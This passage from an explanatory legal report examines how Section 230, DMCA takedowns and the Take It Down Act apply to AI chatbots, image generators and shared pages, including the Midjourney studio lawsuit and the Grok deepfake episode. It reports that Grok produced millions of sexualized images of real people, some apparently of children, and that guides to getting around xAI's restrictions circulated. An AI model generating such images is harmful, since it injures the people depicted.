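In March 2023 Senator Marco Rubio introduced a bill that would have treated platforms as the providers of content that their algorithms amplify. In June Senator Josh Hawley introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which would have removed that immunity for claims related to generative AI. Senator Ted Cruz blocked Hawley's bill with an objection. Neither bill became law, and Hawley has since argued for repealing Section 230 altogether.

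Hawley's approach could have had a large effect on shared pages. A fake guide that a criminal dictates to Claude word for word is arguably "related to" generative AI, so Anthropic might have lost its protection for text it did nothing to shape. A bill that removed protection only for what a model adds would match EFF's spectrum more closely, but it would probably change little, because courts already seem to be moving in that direction.

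Later proposals have also made little progress. In August 2026, Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) argued that Congress had mostly talked about reform and repeal, while the courts had done much more to weaken the law. A House Democrat has proposed a draft bill that would make it easier to sue AI developers for damages, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Congress did pass a narrower law, the Take It Down Act, which requires platforms to remove intimate images on request. Even if Congress repealed Section 230 entirely, the First Amendment may still protect hosts from some claims over their decision to carry other people's speech. Brannon and Holmes (2024), in *Section 230*, a report for Congress, think this protection is probably narrower than the current immunity.

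Clear answers from the appeals courts may also take longer now. On 10 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, which covers Silicon Valley, ruled that a company cannot immediately appeal when a trial judge denies it Section 230 protection (Nguyen, 2026, *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc*). EFF's Cope (2026) objects in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that even small hosts will have to pay for long lawsuits before they can win. An AI company that loses on Section 230 will usually have to wait for a final judgment before it can appeal, and many companies will settle first. But a plaintiff can appeal at once if a judge dismisses the whole case on those grounds, so the first appellate ruling on a model's words may come from a case that an AI company won in the trial court. Candidates include the lawsuits over sexual images that Grok made of real people,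 including one by three teenagers in Tennessee (Miller, 2026, *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*).

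## Copyright complaints, and how notice systems are abused

Suppose the tenant had asked the chatbot for the first chapter of a new novel, received it almost word for word and shared the chat. Section 230 does not cover federal copyright claims, so the AI company would have to rely on a different defense against the novel's publisher, Section 512 of the copyright statute, which Congress added in 1998 through the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). Section 512 is a conditional exemption like the EU's, but it sets out the complaint procedure in more detail. People have also misused it for years, and AI providers can learn from that record.

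### What Section 512 requires

*Title 17* of the U.S. Code protects a host from paying damages for infringement "by reason of the storage at the direction of a user". A host loses this protection if it knows that particular material infringes copyright and leaves it up. This knowledge can be *actual* or *red-flag*, meaning the host knows facts that would make the infringement obvious to any reasonable person. In 2012, in Viacom's lawsuit against YouTube, a federal appeals court in New York held that both kinds must concern specific items. A host that knows only that its users upload pirated films has neither kind. Courts leave searching for infringements to copyright owners, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers Under Section 512(c)*.

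Once a host knows about an infringing item, it must remove it "expeditiously", a word the statute does not define. It must not profit directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control. It must also register an agent to receive complaints and close the accounts of repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances". The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *17.32 Copyright—Affirmative Defense—Limitation on Liability* explains that the host has to prove at trial that it qualifies for the limit on liability.

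A valid notice identifies the copyrighted work and gives enough information to find the copy. A notice without these details does not count as evidence that the host knew about the infringement. A letter about "Star Wars pictures all over your gallery" would therefore probably not oblige the host to remove anything.

The user can reply with a counter-notice. If the user sends one on Monday 2 March 2026, the host should restore the page between 16 and 20 March, 10 to 14 business days later, unless the complainant has sued the user by then. A false complaint can therefore keep a lawful page offline for two weeks even if the user answers it the same day.

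The procedure also demands more of the user than of the complainant. The user must declare under penalty of perjury a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake, agree to the authority of an American court, and give a name, address and telephone number, which the host passes to the complainant. Many anonymous users would rather lose the page than accept these terms. The complainant swears only to being authorized to act for the copyright owner, so a false claim that the page infringes is not perjury.

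Hosts have good reason to side with the complainant. The *DMCA Takedown Policy* of GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, notes that one infringement claim can lead to damages of up to $150,000. If GitHub removes a lawful project in good faith and follows the counter-notice procedure, the user who posted it cannot sue GitHub over the removal. Even a host that ignores the counter-notice faces little risk from such a suit if its terms let it remove anything for any reason, as OpenAI's terms for ChatGPT Sites do. This incentive also helps some genuine victims, since X has acted faster on copyright complaints about intimate images than on complaints under its own policy.

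### Why false complaints seldom cost their senders anything

Section 512(f) is supposed to deter abuse by making anyone who "knowingly materially misrepresents" that material infringes pay the resulting damages and legal costs. The word "knowingly" has made this rule weak. In 2007 Universal Music had YouTube remove a short home video of Stephanie Lenz's toddler dancing to a Prince song, and Lenz sued. The Ninth Circuit held in 2015 that a sender must consider whether the use was *fair use*, the American exception for purposes such as criticism and parody. But a sender who honestly concludes that it was not fair use is not liable, even if that conclusion is unreasonable. The parties settled in 2018.

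Some victims of abusive notices have won in court. In 2004 a court found that Diebold, a maker of voting machines, had knowingly misused the notice procedure against people who published its internal emails, and Diebold paid $125,000. In 2015 a blogger and his host, Automattic, won about $25,000 from a man who had used a false notice to remove an interview he regretted giving. The man never appeared in court. Sums like these rarely justify a lawsuit, and many senders use false names or live abroad.

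Section 512 also doesn't require hosts to act against people who repeatedly send false notices, although it does require them to act against repeat infringers. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to suspend both groups.

### Midjourney and the studios

Disney and Universal's *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025) is the most important test of these rules for AI images. It was the first case that major Hollywood studios brought against a generative AI company (Radel-Cormann, 2025, *Lawsuit filed by Disney & Universal against Midjourney*). The studios claim that Midjourney itself copies, displays and distributes their characters, citing prompts such as "Chewbacca, screenshot from movie". They also object to the use of their characters in training, according to *Midjourney can't force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* (2026),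 a post on the law professor Rebecca Tushnet's blog. Warner Bros. brought a similar suit, and the two became one case in November 2025, Law360 reported.

According to a summary by the European Audiovisual Observatory (2025), the studios also argue that Midjourney would be liable even if it blamed its subscribers, because it can keep copyrighted works out of its training data and control what subscribers ask for.

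The Express Tribune's *Midjourney responds to Disney and Universal lawsuit* (2025) reports that Midjourney's main defense is that training on the studios' works is fair use. Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* reports that Midjourney has also said the studios could have sent takedown notices. The lawyers in that article disagreed about whether Section 512 covers a company like Midjourney. One person quoted there objected that Midjourney, unlike YouTube, created the work.

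Midjourney gained another argument in March 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Cox v. Sony Music* that internet access companies have only limited liability for their customers' infringement. Midjourney then asked the court hearing its own case to reject the claim that it contributed to its users' infringement, arguing that there is no evidence it encouraged them to produce copyrighted material (Mealey's, *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case*, 2026). The studios answered that *Cox* does not protect a company that intentionally promotes infringement (Law360, *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*). In its August reply, Midjourney argued that the studios need evidence of "clear" and "affirmative" encouragement (MLex, *Midjourney replies, supports of judgment vs. Disney, Warner US copyright claims*, 2026).

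The case was still at the evidence stage on 29 September 2026, when a magistrate judge approved a procedure under which Midjourney must copy the training data for versions 4 to 8 of its models to storage controlled by the studios' lawyers, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026). In an earlier dispute over how easily the model produces the characters, Midjourney wanted every prompt the studios had tried, presumably to show how much effort it took to get an infringing picture. In June the magistrate judge refused to make Disney disclose the prompts whose results were not in the complaint, and Midjourney has asked for a review of that ruling.

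### Whether Midjourney merely stores the picture

If a subscriber types the Chewbacca prompt and the picture appears on Midjourney's Explore page, Section 512 covers only infringement that results from storing the picture. It does not cover generating the picture or training the model on *Star Wars* films. The studios could still sue over how Midjourney made the pictures, even if it removed every reported one within minutes.

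The exemption could still matter for the Explore page, where the picture sits on Midjourney's servers and strangers see it. Midjourney would first have to show that it displays the picture at the user's direction. Courts have been generous to hosts on this point. In Viacom, the appeals court allowed YouTube to convert uploaded videos into other formats and to suggest related ones automatically. But in 2017 the Ninth Circuit was stricter with LiveJournal, a blogging site whose moderators chose which celebrity photographs to publish. It held that a jury might find that LiveJournal, rather than its users, was responsible for posting the photographs.

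Midjourney also selects what appears on Explore and uses the page to promote its service, according to the Center for Art Law's *Framing the Future* (2025). The subscriber who asked for a picture of Chewbacca did not necessarily ask anyone to exhibit it. Midjourney could reply that its subscribers accept public display as a condition of the cheaper plans, and that software selects the pictures without any employee looking at them. This is a reasonable defense of the selection, but a weaker defense of the decision to make pictures public by default.

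The condition about profit and control is also a difficulty. Courts usually don't find that a host controls infringement just because it can delete a user's upload. Midjourney, however, chooses what its model is trained on and can refuse a prompt before any picture exists, which gives it much more control than YouTube has over a video. It charges $10 to $120 a month, but would probably argue that subscribers pay for pictures in general, not for pictures of Chewbacca.

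Whether Midjourney has red-flag knowledge is less clear. It receives the prompt along with the picture, and the word "Chewbacca" would alert any person who read it. But it may be that nobody at the company has read it, and no court appears to have decided whether software that processes a prompt can give a host this kind of knowledge. If the studios persuaded a court to apply Judge Seeborg's remarks about Meta's ad-review software to Midjourney, the company could lose the exemption for any picture whose prompt names a famous character.

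The rule on repeat infringers is also poorly suited to AI providers. Congress assumed the user is the infringer, so closing a few accounts would stop most of the harm. But if thousands of Midjourney subscribers each ask for one Disney character, closing all their accounts won't change what the model generates for the next person.

Midjourney therefore probably can't claim that it merely stores the picture, although it might persuade a court that it merely stores pictures that subscribers upload as a starting point. For a shared conversation, the exemption depends on who supplied the copied text. If a user pastes in a chapter of a novel, asks for a summary and shares the conversation, the AI company has a good claim to the exemption for the chapter. If the model reproduced the chapter from its training data, the company could claim the exemption at most for keeping the shared page online,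 and the publisher would sue it over the reproduction.

*Cox* could weaken the whole notice system if courts extend it to hosts. A host that is seldom liable for its users' infringement needs the exemption less and has less reason to act on notices. But *Cox* concerns liability for what customers do, so Midjourney can't use it to answer the claim that Midjourney itself infringes copyright. AI providers may therefore have a stronger reason than ordinary hosts to respond to copyright complaints.

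### Disney's letter to Character.AI

In September 2025, Disney sent Character.AI a letter demanding that it stop offering chatbots that imitated Disney characters such as Spider-Man and Darth Vader. Axios reported the letter at the end of that month. Character.AI removed the bots Disney had named, and Disney did not need to sue. The company said its users had created the bots and that it responds quickly when rights holders report content.

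Character.AI acted as an ordinary host would, which was appropriate for part of each bot. As with a custom GPT, Section 512 could cover the name, picture and description that a user supplied, but not what the model says in conversation. If the bot recites film dialogue, Character.AI faces the same problem as Midjourney. Once the bots were gone, neither side had much reason to go to court over this distinction. The removal also left the model unchanged, so another user could describe Spider-Man again without using the name.

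### How many complaints are wrong

The usual baseline for how often takedown requests are faulty is a 2016 study by Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield, *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*. They checked a random sample of about 1,800 requests from a set of more than 108 million in Lumen, a public archive of takedown requests that Google and some other companies contribute to. In about 4% of the sample, the page plainly did not match the copyrighted work named in the request. At that rate, the whole set, which covered six months, would include about 4.5 million such requests. Nearly 30% of the sample was questionable, counting both these mismatches and requests that raised other serious doubts, such as possible fair use.

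The same researchers looked separately at requests to Google's image search, which were more likely to come from individuals and small businesses. About 70% of these requests raised serious questions. One person had sent more than half of all the image search requests, and without them the share raising serious questions fell to about 37%.

These numbers are from 2013 and are based almost entirely on complaints to a search engine, most of which companies sent in bulk using software. They are not a basis for estimating what share of complaints about shared chats or artifacts would be false. A complaint counted as "questionable" may still be valid, since only a court can settle a claim of fair use. The 4% figure is more reliable, because a person can compare the page with the work.

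The comparison between the two groups of requests is probably more useful to AI providers. The complaints they receive are more likely to resemble the image search group, in which ordinary people write about a picture or a page they dislike and one persistent sender can distort the totals.

### Complaints made in bad faith

Random samples like this one are a poor way to find deliberate fraud, because a good fake looks like an ordinary complaint. Shreya Tewari, a researcher at Lumen, looked instead for notices that resembled each other. Her *Over Thirty Thousand DMCA Notices Reveal an Organized Attempt to Abuse Copyright Law* (2022) describes a large group of notices that used much the same trick, mostly to hide news articles from Google's search results.

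Someone who wants to bury a critical article can copy it onto a blog or fake news site, date the copy earlier than the original, and then report the original as the infringing copy. An employee who checks the claim finds two identical texts, and the complainant's appears to be older. Eliminalia, a Spanish company that cleaned up clients' reputations, used false copyright complaints extensively, according to leaked files that the journalism group Forbidden Stories and its partners reported on in 2023.

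AI providers are unusually well placed to catch this. OpenAI knows to the second when ChatGPT wrote the answer in a shared chat, so a user could not have backdated it. But a matching blog post with an earlier date can still look plausible, because models sometimes reproduce text from their training data. The provider would have to check whether the post existed on its stated date, perhaps using the Wayback Machine or its own stored copies of the web. An employee with a queue of complaints and a legal incentive to delete will often skip that check.

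Competitors also abuse the system. In November 2023 Google sued two men it believed to be in Vietnam, partly under Section 512(f). According to Google, they had used at least 65 accounts to send false notices against more than 117,000 web addresses, many of them belonging to rival sellers of printed T-shirts. If a false notice removes a shop from search results in early December, the shop loses its Christmas sales even if a counter-notice later restores it. The defendants did not appear in court, so the case did little to clarify what a victim has to prove.

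Google was well placed to bring the case because it could compare notices across many accounts, while each shop saw only the complaint against itself. An AI company that hosts shared pages can make the same comparison, and could probably recognize a campaign against its users long before any of them could.

### Anthropic's notice to GitHub

Honest mistakes can also lead to the removal of a lot of material. In late March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published part of the source code of Claude Code. *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026) describes a 512,000-line file that people soon copied to GitHub. Anthropic sent GitHub a DMCA notice, and GitHub disabled more than 8,100 repositories (project folders of code) (PiunikaWeb, 2026).

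Many of those repositories had nothing to do with the leak. GitHub users can *fork* a repository, or make their own copy to modify, and GitHub treats a repository and all its forks as one network. According to Anthropic, the copy it had reported was in the same network as its own public Claude Code repository, which thousands of people had forked with the company's permission. One developer, Theo, lost a fork in which he had only edited a *skill*, a file of instructions for the model.

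Anthropic then cut the complaint down to one repository and 96 forks, withdrawing its claim against nearly 99% of what GitHub had disabled, according to APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*, which reposts a PC Mag article. The withdrawal suggests that most of the 8,000 repositories were not copies or adaptations of the leaked code, although The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times* repeated a newspaper report that they were.

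One notice could reach so far because of GitHub's rules on forks. Before 2014, GitHub automatically disabled every fork along with the original. It ended this practice in *A Better DMCA Process* (2014) because forks often differ from their parent, and told copyright owners to report each one. GitHub kept an exception for networks of more than 100 repositories. It may disable the whole network if the complainant states, based on a representative number of forks, that "all or most" infringe to the same extent as the original.

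GitHub publishes the notices it receives, with a comment on how it handled them. In its comment on the 2026 notice, GitHub recorded that it had acted against an "entire network of 8.1K repositories". Anthropic had used the exception before. GitHub (2025) processed a March 2025 notice against 438 repositories, commenting that the company had alleged that all or most of the forks infringed. Anthropic presumably made the same statement in 2026, without checking the network for its own customers' legitimate copies.

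The writer Gergely Orosz called the 2026 notice DMCA abuse and said it was not legal. He was right to object, but his legal claim is doubtful. The notice looks like carelessness, since Anthropic had no reason to attack people who were using its product as intended, and it withdrew the claim when the mistake became known. Section 512(f) punishes only knowing misrepresentation, so Theo would probably recover nothing, as Lenz's case shows.

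It was also unclear how much of the leaked code was protected by copyright. Ball (2026), in *Anthropic Code Crisis Creates Copyright Contradiction*, points out that American copyright requires a human author and that Anthropic has publicly said Claude writes much of its code. Courts have not settled how much human involvement is enough. The same doubt will affect complaints about artifacts. If a user reports that someone copied the calculator Claude wrote for him, Anthropic can't easily tell whether he owns any copyright in it.

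A larger removal followed in November 2026. The company Web Sheriff complained on behalf of the maker of Wand, a program that adds cheats to computer games, about Wand-Enhancer, a free tool that unlocks Wand's paid features. The notice listed four files but also contained the "all or most" statement, and GitHub acted against 102,000 repositories, according to Van der Sar's *Takedown Notice Hits 102,000 Wand-Enhancer Repositories on GitHub*. All of GitHub's takedowns in 2025 affected 47,228 repositories.

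Most forks probably did contain the four files, because Wand-Enhancer's instructions told people to make a fork in order to build the program, so the size of the takedown alone does not make it over-removal. GitHub's procedure treated Anthropic's statement, which was wrong, the same way as Web Sheriff's, which may well have been right. The developer deleted the files and kept the main repository online, but at least some of the older forks were still disabled when Van der Sar checked.

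Chatbot companies will face the same problem, because visitors can "remix" a shared artifact or canvas page into their own version. If Anthropic disabled every remix of a reported artifact, it would repeat GitHub's mistake. It could avoid this by comparing the contents of each remix with the reported artifact.

GitHub is more careful with complaints that a tool breaks a technical lock on copyrighted material. Lawyers and engineers review the claim, and GitHub leaves the code up if they can't decide. This may be partly because Section 512 protects hosts only against claims of copyright infringement, so GitHub gains no immunity by deleting quickly. GitHub also receives fewer such complaints, so it has more time to study each one.

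### What makes a report useful

A 2026 study of Telegram, a messaging service with large public channels, gives some evidence on how the quality of a report affects removal. In *Binge, Bot, Repeat*, Gyawali, Kaur and colleagues built software that finds channels sharing pirated films. They reported 1,101 channels to Telegram between February and April, and 524 were inaccessible within two weeks. They also sent film companies reports on 14,742 posts, each with the address, a screenshot, the film's title and a description of what the post was for.

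Fourteen film companies replied. Four said the extra context helped them judge and rank the reports, while three asked to receive only the address in future. Telegram later removed a median of 31.4% of the reported posts for the companies that valued context, compared with 12.7% for the others. Gyawali and colleagues say the difference does not establish cause, since many other things affect removal.

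The evidence is even weaker than that caveat suggests. The comparison involves only seven companies. The reported difference is statistically significant (p < 0.05), but with groups of four and three, an exact rank test can reach that level only if it is one-sided and every company in the first group did better than every company in the second. All seven also seem to have received the full reports at first, so the study mostly compares kinds of companies rather than kinds of reports. A company that reads the context may have a larger or more diligent team, which sends Telegram more and better notices.

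Context may still help, because a reviewer who sees only an address has to work out what is wrong with the page. For a fake download page on claude.ai, the clearest sign of fraud may be the advertisement that led there, which the page doesn't show. A Section 512 notice must identify the work and the copy but need not include an explanation of why the use is not fair, so the reviewer often lacks the most important information.

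Detailed reports also take longer to read. Five of the fourteen film companies asked for one batch of reports a day because separate alerts would have overwhelmed their staff. A daily batch is sensible for pirated films, but it could delay a response by up to a day, which is too slow for a malware page.

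## Intimate images, Grok and the 48-hour rule

Since 19 May 2026, the Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request, whether the image is a real photograph or an AI-made fake. Before then, people who found sexual images of themselves online had no federal right comparable to the removal procedure American copyright owners have had since 1998. The Act was written for services where people post things for one another to see, so it is unclear how much it requires of a company that mainly sells a chatbot or an image generator.

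### Fifty fake nudes on X

In 2024 a team led by Qiwei Li, a doctoral student at the University of Michigan, tested how the social network X responded to reports of intimate images. To avoid posting pictures of real victims, the researchers used AI to make 50 realistic nude images of people who do not exist. They posted the images on X and, posing as the people shown, reported 25 through X's own form for non-consensual nudity and 25 as copyright complaints. *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026) reports that X removed all 25 images in the copyright group within 25 hours and none of the others during the three-week study.

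Chance can't explain a gap that large, but the sample is small and comes from one platform in one period. If X had been acting on one nudity report in ten, there would still have been about a 7% chance of seeing no removals among 25. The people in the pictures were also fictional, so they had no friends, lawyers or journalists pressing X to act, as real victims sometimes do. The result doesn't show whether X's reviewers rejected the nudity reports or never looked at them.

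Li concludes that X responds to legal pressure and not to its own stated policies. That seems right for X in 2024, though Li didn't test any other company. American copyright requires a human author, so purely AI-generated pictures probably have no copyright owner, and X took down 25 of them on claims that were probably invalid. Its reviewers could hardly have known this, but X may act quickly on copyright claims partly because nobody checks them much.

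Copyright is a poor remedy for victims of intimate image abuse. A woman usually owns the copyright in a picture she took of herself, but not in one her former partner took, and she has no copyright in a fake that a stranger generated.

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the audit since the 48-hour duty began, and a legitimate one would be hard to run. A request under the Act must come from a real, identifiable person who states in good faith that the image is not consensual, which a volunteer who had agreed to the experiment couldn't honestly do.

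### What the Act requires

The Act has a criminal part and a removal part. Under the criminal part, in force since May 2025, knowingly publishing intimate images of someone without their consent carries up to two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. A fake counts if a reasonable person could not tell it from a real picture. By May 2026 the Justice Department had won one conviction and announced two arrests, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at the firm Covington & Burling.

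The removal part of the U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) is the one that concerns hosts. Suppose someone posts a fake nude of Anna Keller on X. Her written request must contain her signature, enough information to find the image, a brief statement that she believes in good faith that it is not consensual, and her contact details. Someone she authorizes can send the request for her. If X receives a valid request at nine on Saturday morning, it must remove the image as soon as possible, and by nine on Monday morning at the latest, whereas copyright law only requires a host to act "expeditiously".

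The Act takes its definition of an intimate image from a 2022 law. Broadly, the image has to show genitals, a woman's nipple or a sexual act. A fake picture of Keller in a bikini would usually fall outside the definition, however humiliating.

X must also make "reasonable efforts to identify and remove any known identical copies". A platform could argue that a cropped copy is not identical, or that it does not know of copies it never looked for. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the removal rules, reads the duty more strictly. Inside Privacy quotes its guidance as requiring platforms to "find and remove duplicate photos or videos". The FTC also suggests *hashing*, which is computing a short fingerprint of an image so that software can recognize it if someone uploads it again. It recommends sharing these fingerprints, where appropriate, with the National Center for Missing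 and Exploited Children and with StopNCII, a service that helps adults block intimate images of themselves.

This works for a leaked photograph, because people repost the same file. It works much less well for an image generator, because a second user who asks for a nude picture of Keller gets a new image with a new fingerprint. The Act doesn't require the company to stop its model from making that image. An AI company could prevent new images more easily than a forum could, for example by refusing to edit the photograph of Keller that the first user uploaded.

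The rest of the procedure is one-sided. A platform isn't liable for removing an image in good faith, even if the image turns out to be lawful, so long as the circumstances made its publication look unlawful. The Act has no counter-notice, sets no penalty for a false request, and doesn't require the platform to tell the poster that the image was removed. Section 512, the copyright procedure, has a counter-notice and at least a weak penalty for false requests.

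The FTC can treat a failure to "reasonably comply" as a breach of its rules on unfair or deceptive practices, which carries a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation. If the 25 nudity reports that X ignored in 2024 had been valid requests under the Act, and the FTC had counted each one separately, the maximum penalty would have been about $1.3 million. Keller can complain to the FTC through a dedicated website, even without an X account, but the Act gives her no right to sue the platform.

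The FTC has promised to enforce the rules "vigorously". Newsroom America reports that the agency sent warning letters to a dozen websites in May 2026. The FTC does not appear to have brought a case against any platform by early December.

### Who has to meet the deadline

The deadline binds only a *covered platform*, meaning a website, app or online service that serves the public and "primarily provides a forum for user-generated content". The definition also includes any service that publishes or hosts non-consensual intimate images in the regular course of its business, presumably to cover revenge porn sites. The law exempts internet access providers, email, and sites that mainly show their own selected content and let readers comment on it, but it has no exemption for small companies.

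ChatGPT and Claude probably fall outside the definition. People use them mostly to get answers, and a forum is normally a place where people see one another's contributions. A private exchange with a program is hardly a forum, though the FTC could argue that a service full of its users' messages qualifies, because the statute's examples of user content include "messages". The FTC's own examples, as Inside Privacy quotes them, are social media, messaging, image or video sharing and gaming platforms. If a user put a fake nude of Keller in a shared conversation, OpenAI would probably have no legal duty to remove it within 48 hours. OpenAI's own rules might lead it to act as quickly, but the audit of X showed that a company's own rules may not lead to any action.

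ChatGPT Sites is a harder case, because people use it to publish things. The FTC could treat it as a separate online service, but the Act doesn't specify whether to judge a feature alone or the whole product. The Act also lacks an equivalent of the recital in the Digital Services Act that let the European Commission treat WhatsApp's Channels separately from its private messages. An OpenAI customer who uses ChatGPT to build a site where visitors post pictures may also be running a covered platform, with the same 48-hour deadline as X, even if nobody is working at the weekend.

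Midjourney is more likely than ChatGPT to qualify as a covered platform, because its Explore page lets strangers browse many subscribers' pictures. But subscribers pay to make pictures, not to look at other people's, which weighs against coverage. The answer may depend on facts that only Midjourney has, such as how much of its traffic goes to Explore. Midjourney could also argue that its model, not the user, generated the content. A court would probably give that argument little weight, since Congress wrote the Act partly to deal with AI-made images. Some subscribers make their pictures through the company's bot on Discord, a messaging service that looks much more like a covered platform. Discord could therefore face a 48-hour deadline for a fake even if Midjourney faced none for the same image on its own site.

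X is plainly covered. The duty applies to any intimate image "published on the covered platform", no matter who made it, so X couldn't answer Keller by saying that Grok posted the image or that a user asked Grok to make it. This avoids the difficult argument under Section 230 and the Digital Services Act about whose content a model's output is.

Grok also has its own website, which works much like ChatGPT's. SpaceX now owns both X and xAI, the maker of Grok, yet Keller might be able to demand 48-hour removal from X but not from the Grok site. The FTC could try to show that the Grok site hosts such images in the regular course of business, but that would be difficult unless there were many of them or xAI encouraged them.

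### Three million images in eleven days

In late December 2025, users began asking Grok's X account to undress people in photographs. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that they needed only a picture and a few words, and that some of the people shown were children. Grok posted the results publicly on X. According to Techdirt, Elon Musk also asked Grok to put his own head on a picture of a man in a bikini, and replied "perfect" to the result.

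The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced three million sexualized images in this way from 29 December to 8 January, LexisNexis (2026) reported. That is roughly 190 images a minute. About 23,000 of them appeared to depict children. Vergnolle calls these child sexual abuse material, but the group's own wording is more cautious, and whether a particular image is illegal depends on what it shows and on the country.

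The 48-hour rule was not yet in force in January. It would have helped some of the people in these pictures, but many of the images showed them in swimwear and so probably fell outside the Act's definition. Those who did qualify would each have had to find the picture and send a request, while Grok could make and post another version in seconds. The useful step was therefore to change what Grok would make.

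Within about two weeks, X stopped Grok from editing images of real people to put them in revealing clothing or sexual situations, including for paying subscribers, according to Politis' *'X' Rated*. X also said it had removed the sexualized images of children and banned the users responsible.

The campaign group's study found that nearly 30% of the sexualized images of children were still visible in posts on X a week or more after the researchers had identified them, Willis (2026) reports in *Virginia sues SpaceX, Grok for AI-generated, nonconsensual sexualized images*. Some images that X had marked as removed still opened at separate web addresses. Willis doesn't mention whether anyone had reported these images to X, so the figure is evidence of how long they stayed up, not of how quickly X responds to reports.

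The leftover addresses would matter under the Take It Down Act, which requires a platform to remove the image itself. Hiding the post but leaving the picture file on a server would not be enough. AI companies could make the same mistake by disabling the link to a shared conversation but leaving the generated picture at its own address.

Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June 2026, after the 48-hour rule had taken effect, Wired found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an elected American politician still open to visitors on Grok's own website. Guides to getting around xAI's restrictions were circulating publicly. This is the nearest thing to a test of the rule since May, but it is a weak one, because Clubic's summary doesn't mention any removal requests and the site may not be a covered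 platform. It suggests that the clean-up in January dealt with X more thoroughly than with the chatbot's own pages. In the documents for its stock market listing, SpaceX put the legal risks linked to Grok at more than €460 million.

### What regulators have done about Grok

The European Commission opened a formal case against X on 26 January 2026 over whether it properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission therefore doesn't have to decide whether Grok's pictures count as user content.

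Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that X had to include Grok because it is either part of X or a related system. Her argument is persuasive for the Grok account that posts replies on X, but less clear for the separate website. On 3 December 2026 she still described the case as an open test of the law, and the Commission does not appear to have issued any finding or fine over Grok.

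Britain acted earlier, but its case is also unfinished. Ofcom, the communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened an investigation a week later. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In February, according to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom announced that its researchers would test X and Grok from accounts it controlled. Ofcom has since narrowed the case to illegal content, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October. It dropped the part about protecting children from pornography, at least for now, after X fixed a fault in its age checks. It has made no findings on the Grok images.

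Ofcom decided that it could not investigate how the separate Grok service creates illegal images. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that the Online Safety Act generally covers a picture made by a chatbot only if the picture is pornographic, in which case the service needs age checks, or if users can share it with other users of the chatbot. Because the British test depends on whether other users can see the item, a share button could bring a chatbot's picture within the law even if hardly anybody used it. Coverage under the American Take It Down Act depends instead on what a service is mainly for.

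Sharing such images is a crime under British law, and since 6 February 2026 it has also been a crime to create or request them. Platforms must remove illegal content "swiftly" once they know of it, but have no fixed deadline. In February the government proposed a 48-hour limit for intimate images. Ofcom has meanwhile concentrated on stopping the images from spreading, and in September it warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to put measures in place.

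In the United States, the states have taken the main official action over Grok. On 8 December 2026, Virginia and Oregon filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against SpaceX. Virginia claims that the company broke its promises to protect users' content and privacy. It is suing under its consumer protection law, which lets a court impose up to $2,500 for each willful violation. This legal approach is shrewd because Section 230 is a weak defense against claims about the company's own promises and images that its own model made.

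Police have also arrested people for using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, in some cases after X reported them, according to Techdirt. In July xAI sued one of its users over such images while it was defending lawsuits from victims. The user who typed the request deserves blame, but xAI could have made its model refuse, and it did so once enough people complained.

The other legal response is to ban the tools. The EU's ban on AI "nudification" took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Companies may not put an AI system on the European market without adequate safeguards against making such material, for example safe prompt design or abuse detection (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026). Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another law when it had not enforced the one it had. She has a point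 about X, but the ban also applies to generators that host nothing and belong to no social network, which the Digital Services Act barely touches.

Minnesota passed its own ban, and xAI sued in July to block it as unconstitutional. Techdirt, which is critical of Musk, thinks xAI is probably right because the law is so broad.

### Speed against false reports

The Take It Down Act began with a case that most people would find easy to judge. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (Miers, 2025) recounts how classmates of two high school girls used "nudify" tools in October 2023 to make explicit fakes from their social media photographs. The girls' families asked Congress to act, and RAINN, a large American organization against sexual violence, supported the bill. The argument for a short deadline is that a fake nude does most of its damage while classmates or colleagues are passing it around, so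 removing it after three weeks does little good. The audit of X is good evidence that some platforms would not act without a legal duty.

Miers accepts that the harm is serious but calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship". The Electronic Frontier Foundation also opposed it, mainly because it has so few safeguards against false requests. Victims' advocates were divided. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which had long campaigned for a federal criminal law, welcomed the criminal part but objected to the removal part, partly because people could misuse it. President Trump gave some support to that concern in March 2025, when he told Congress that he would use the bill himself because nobody was treated worse online than he was.

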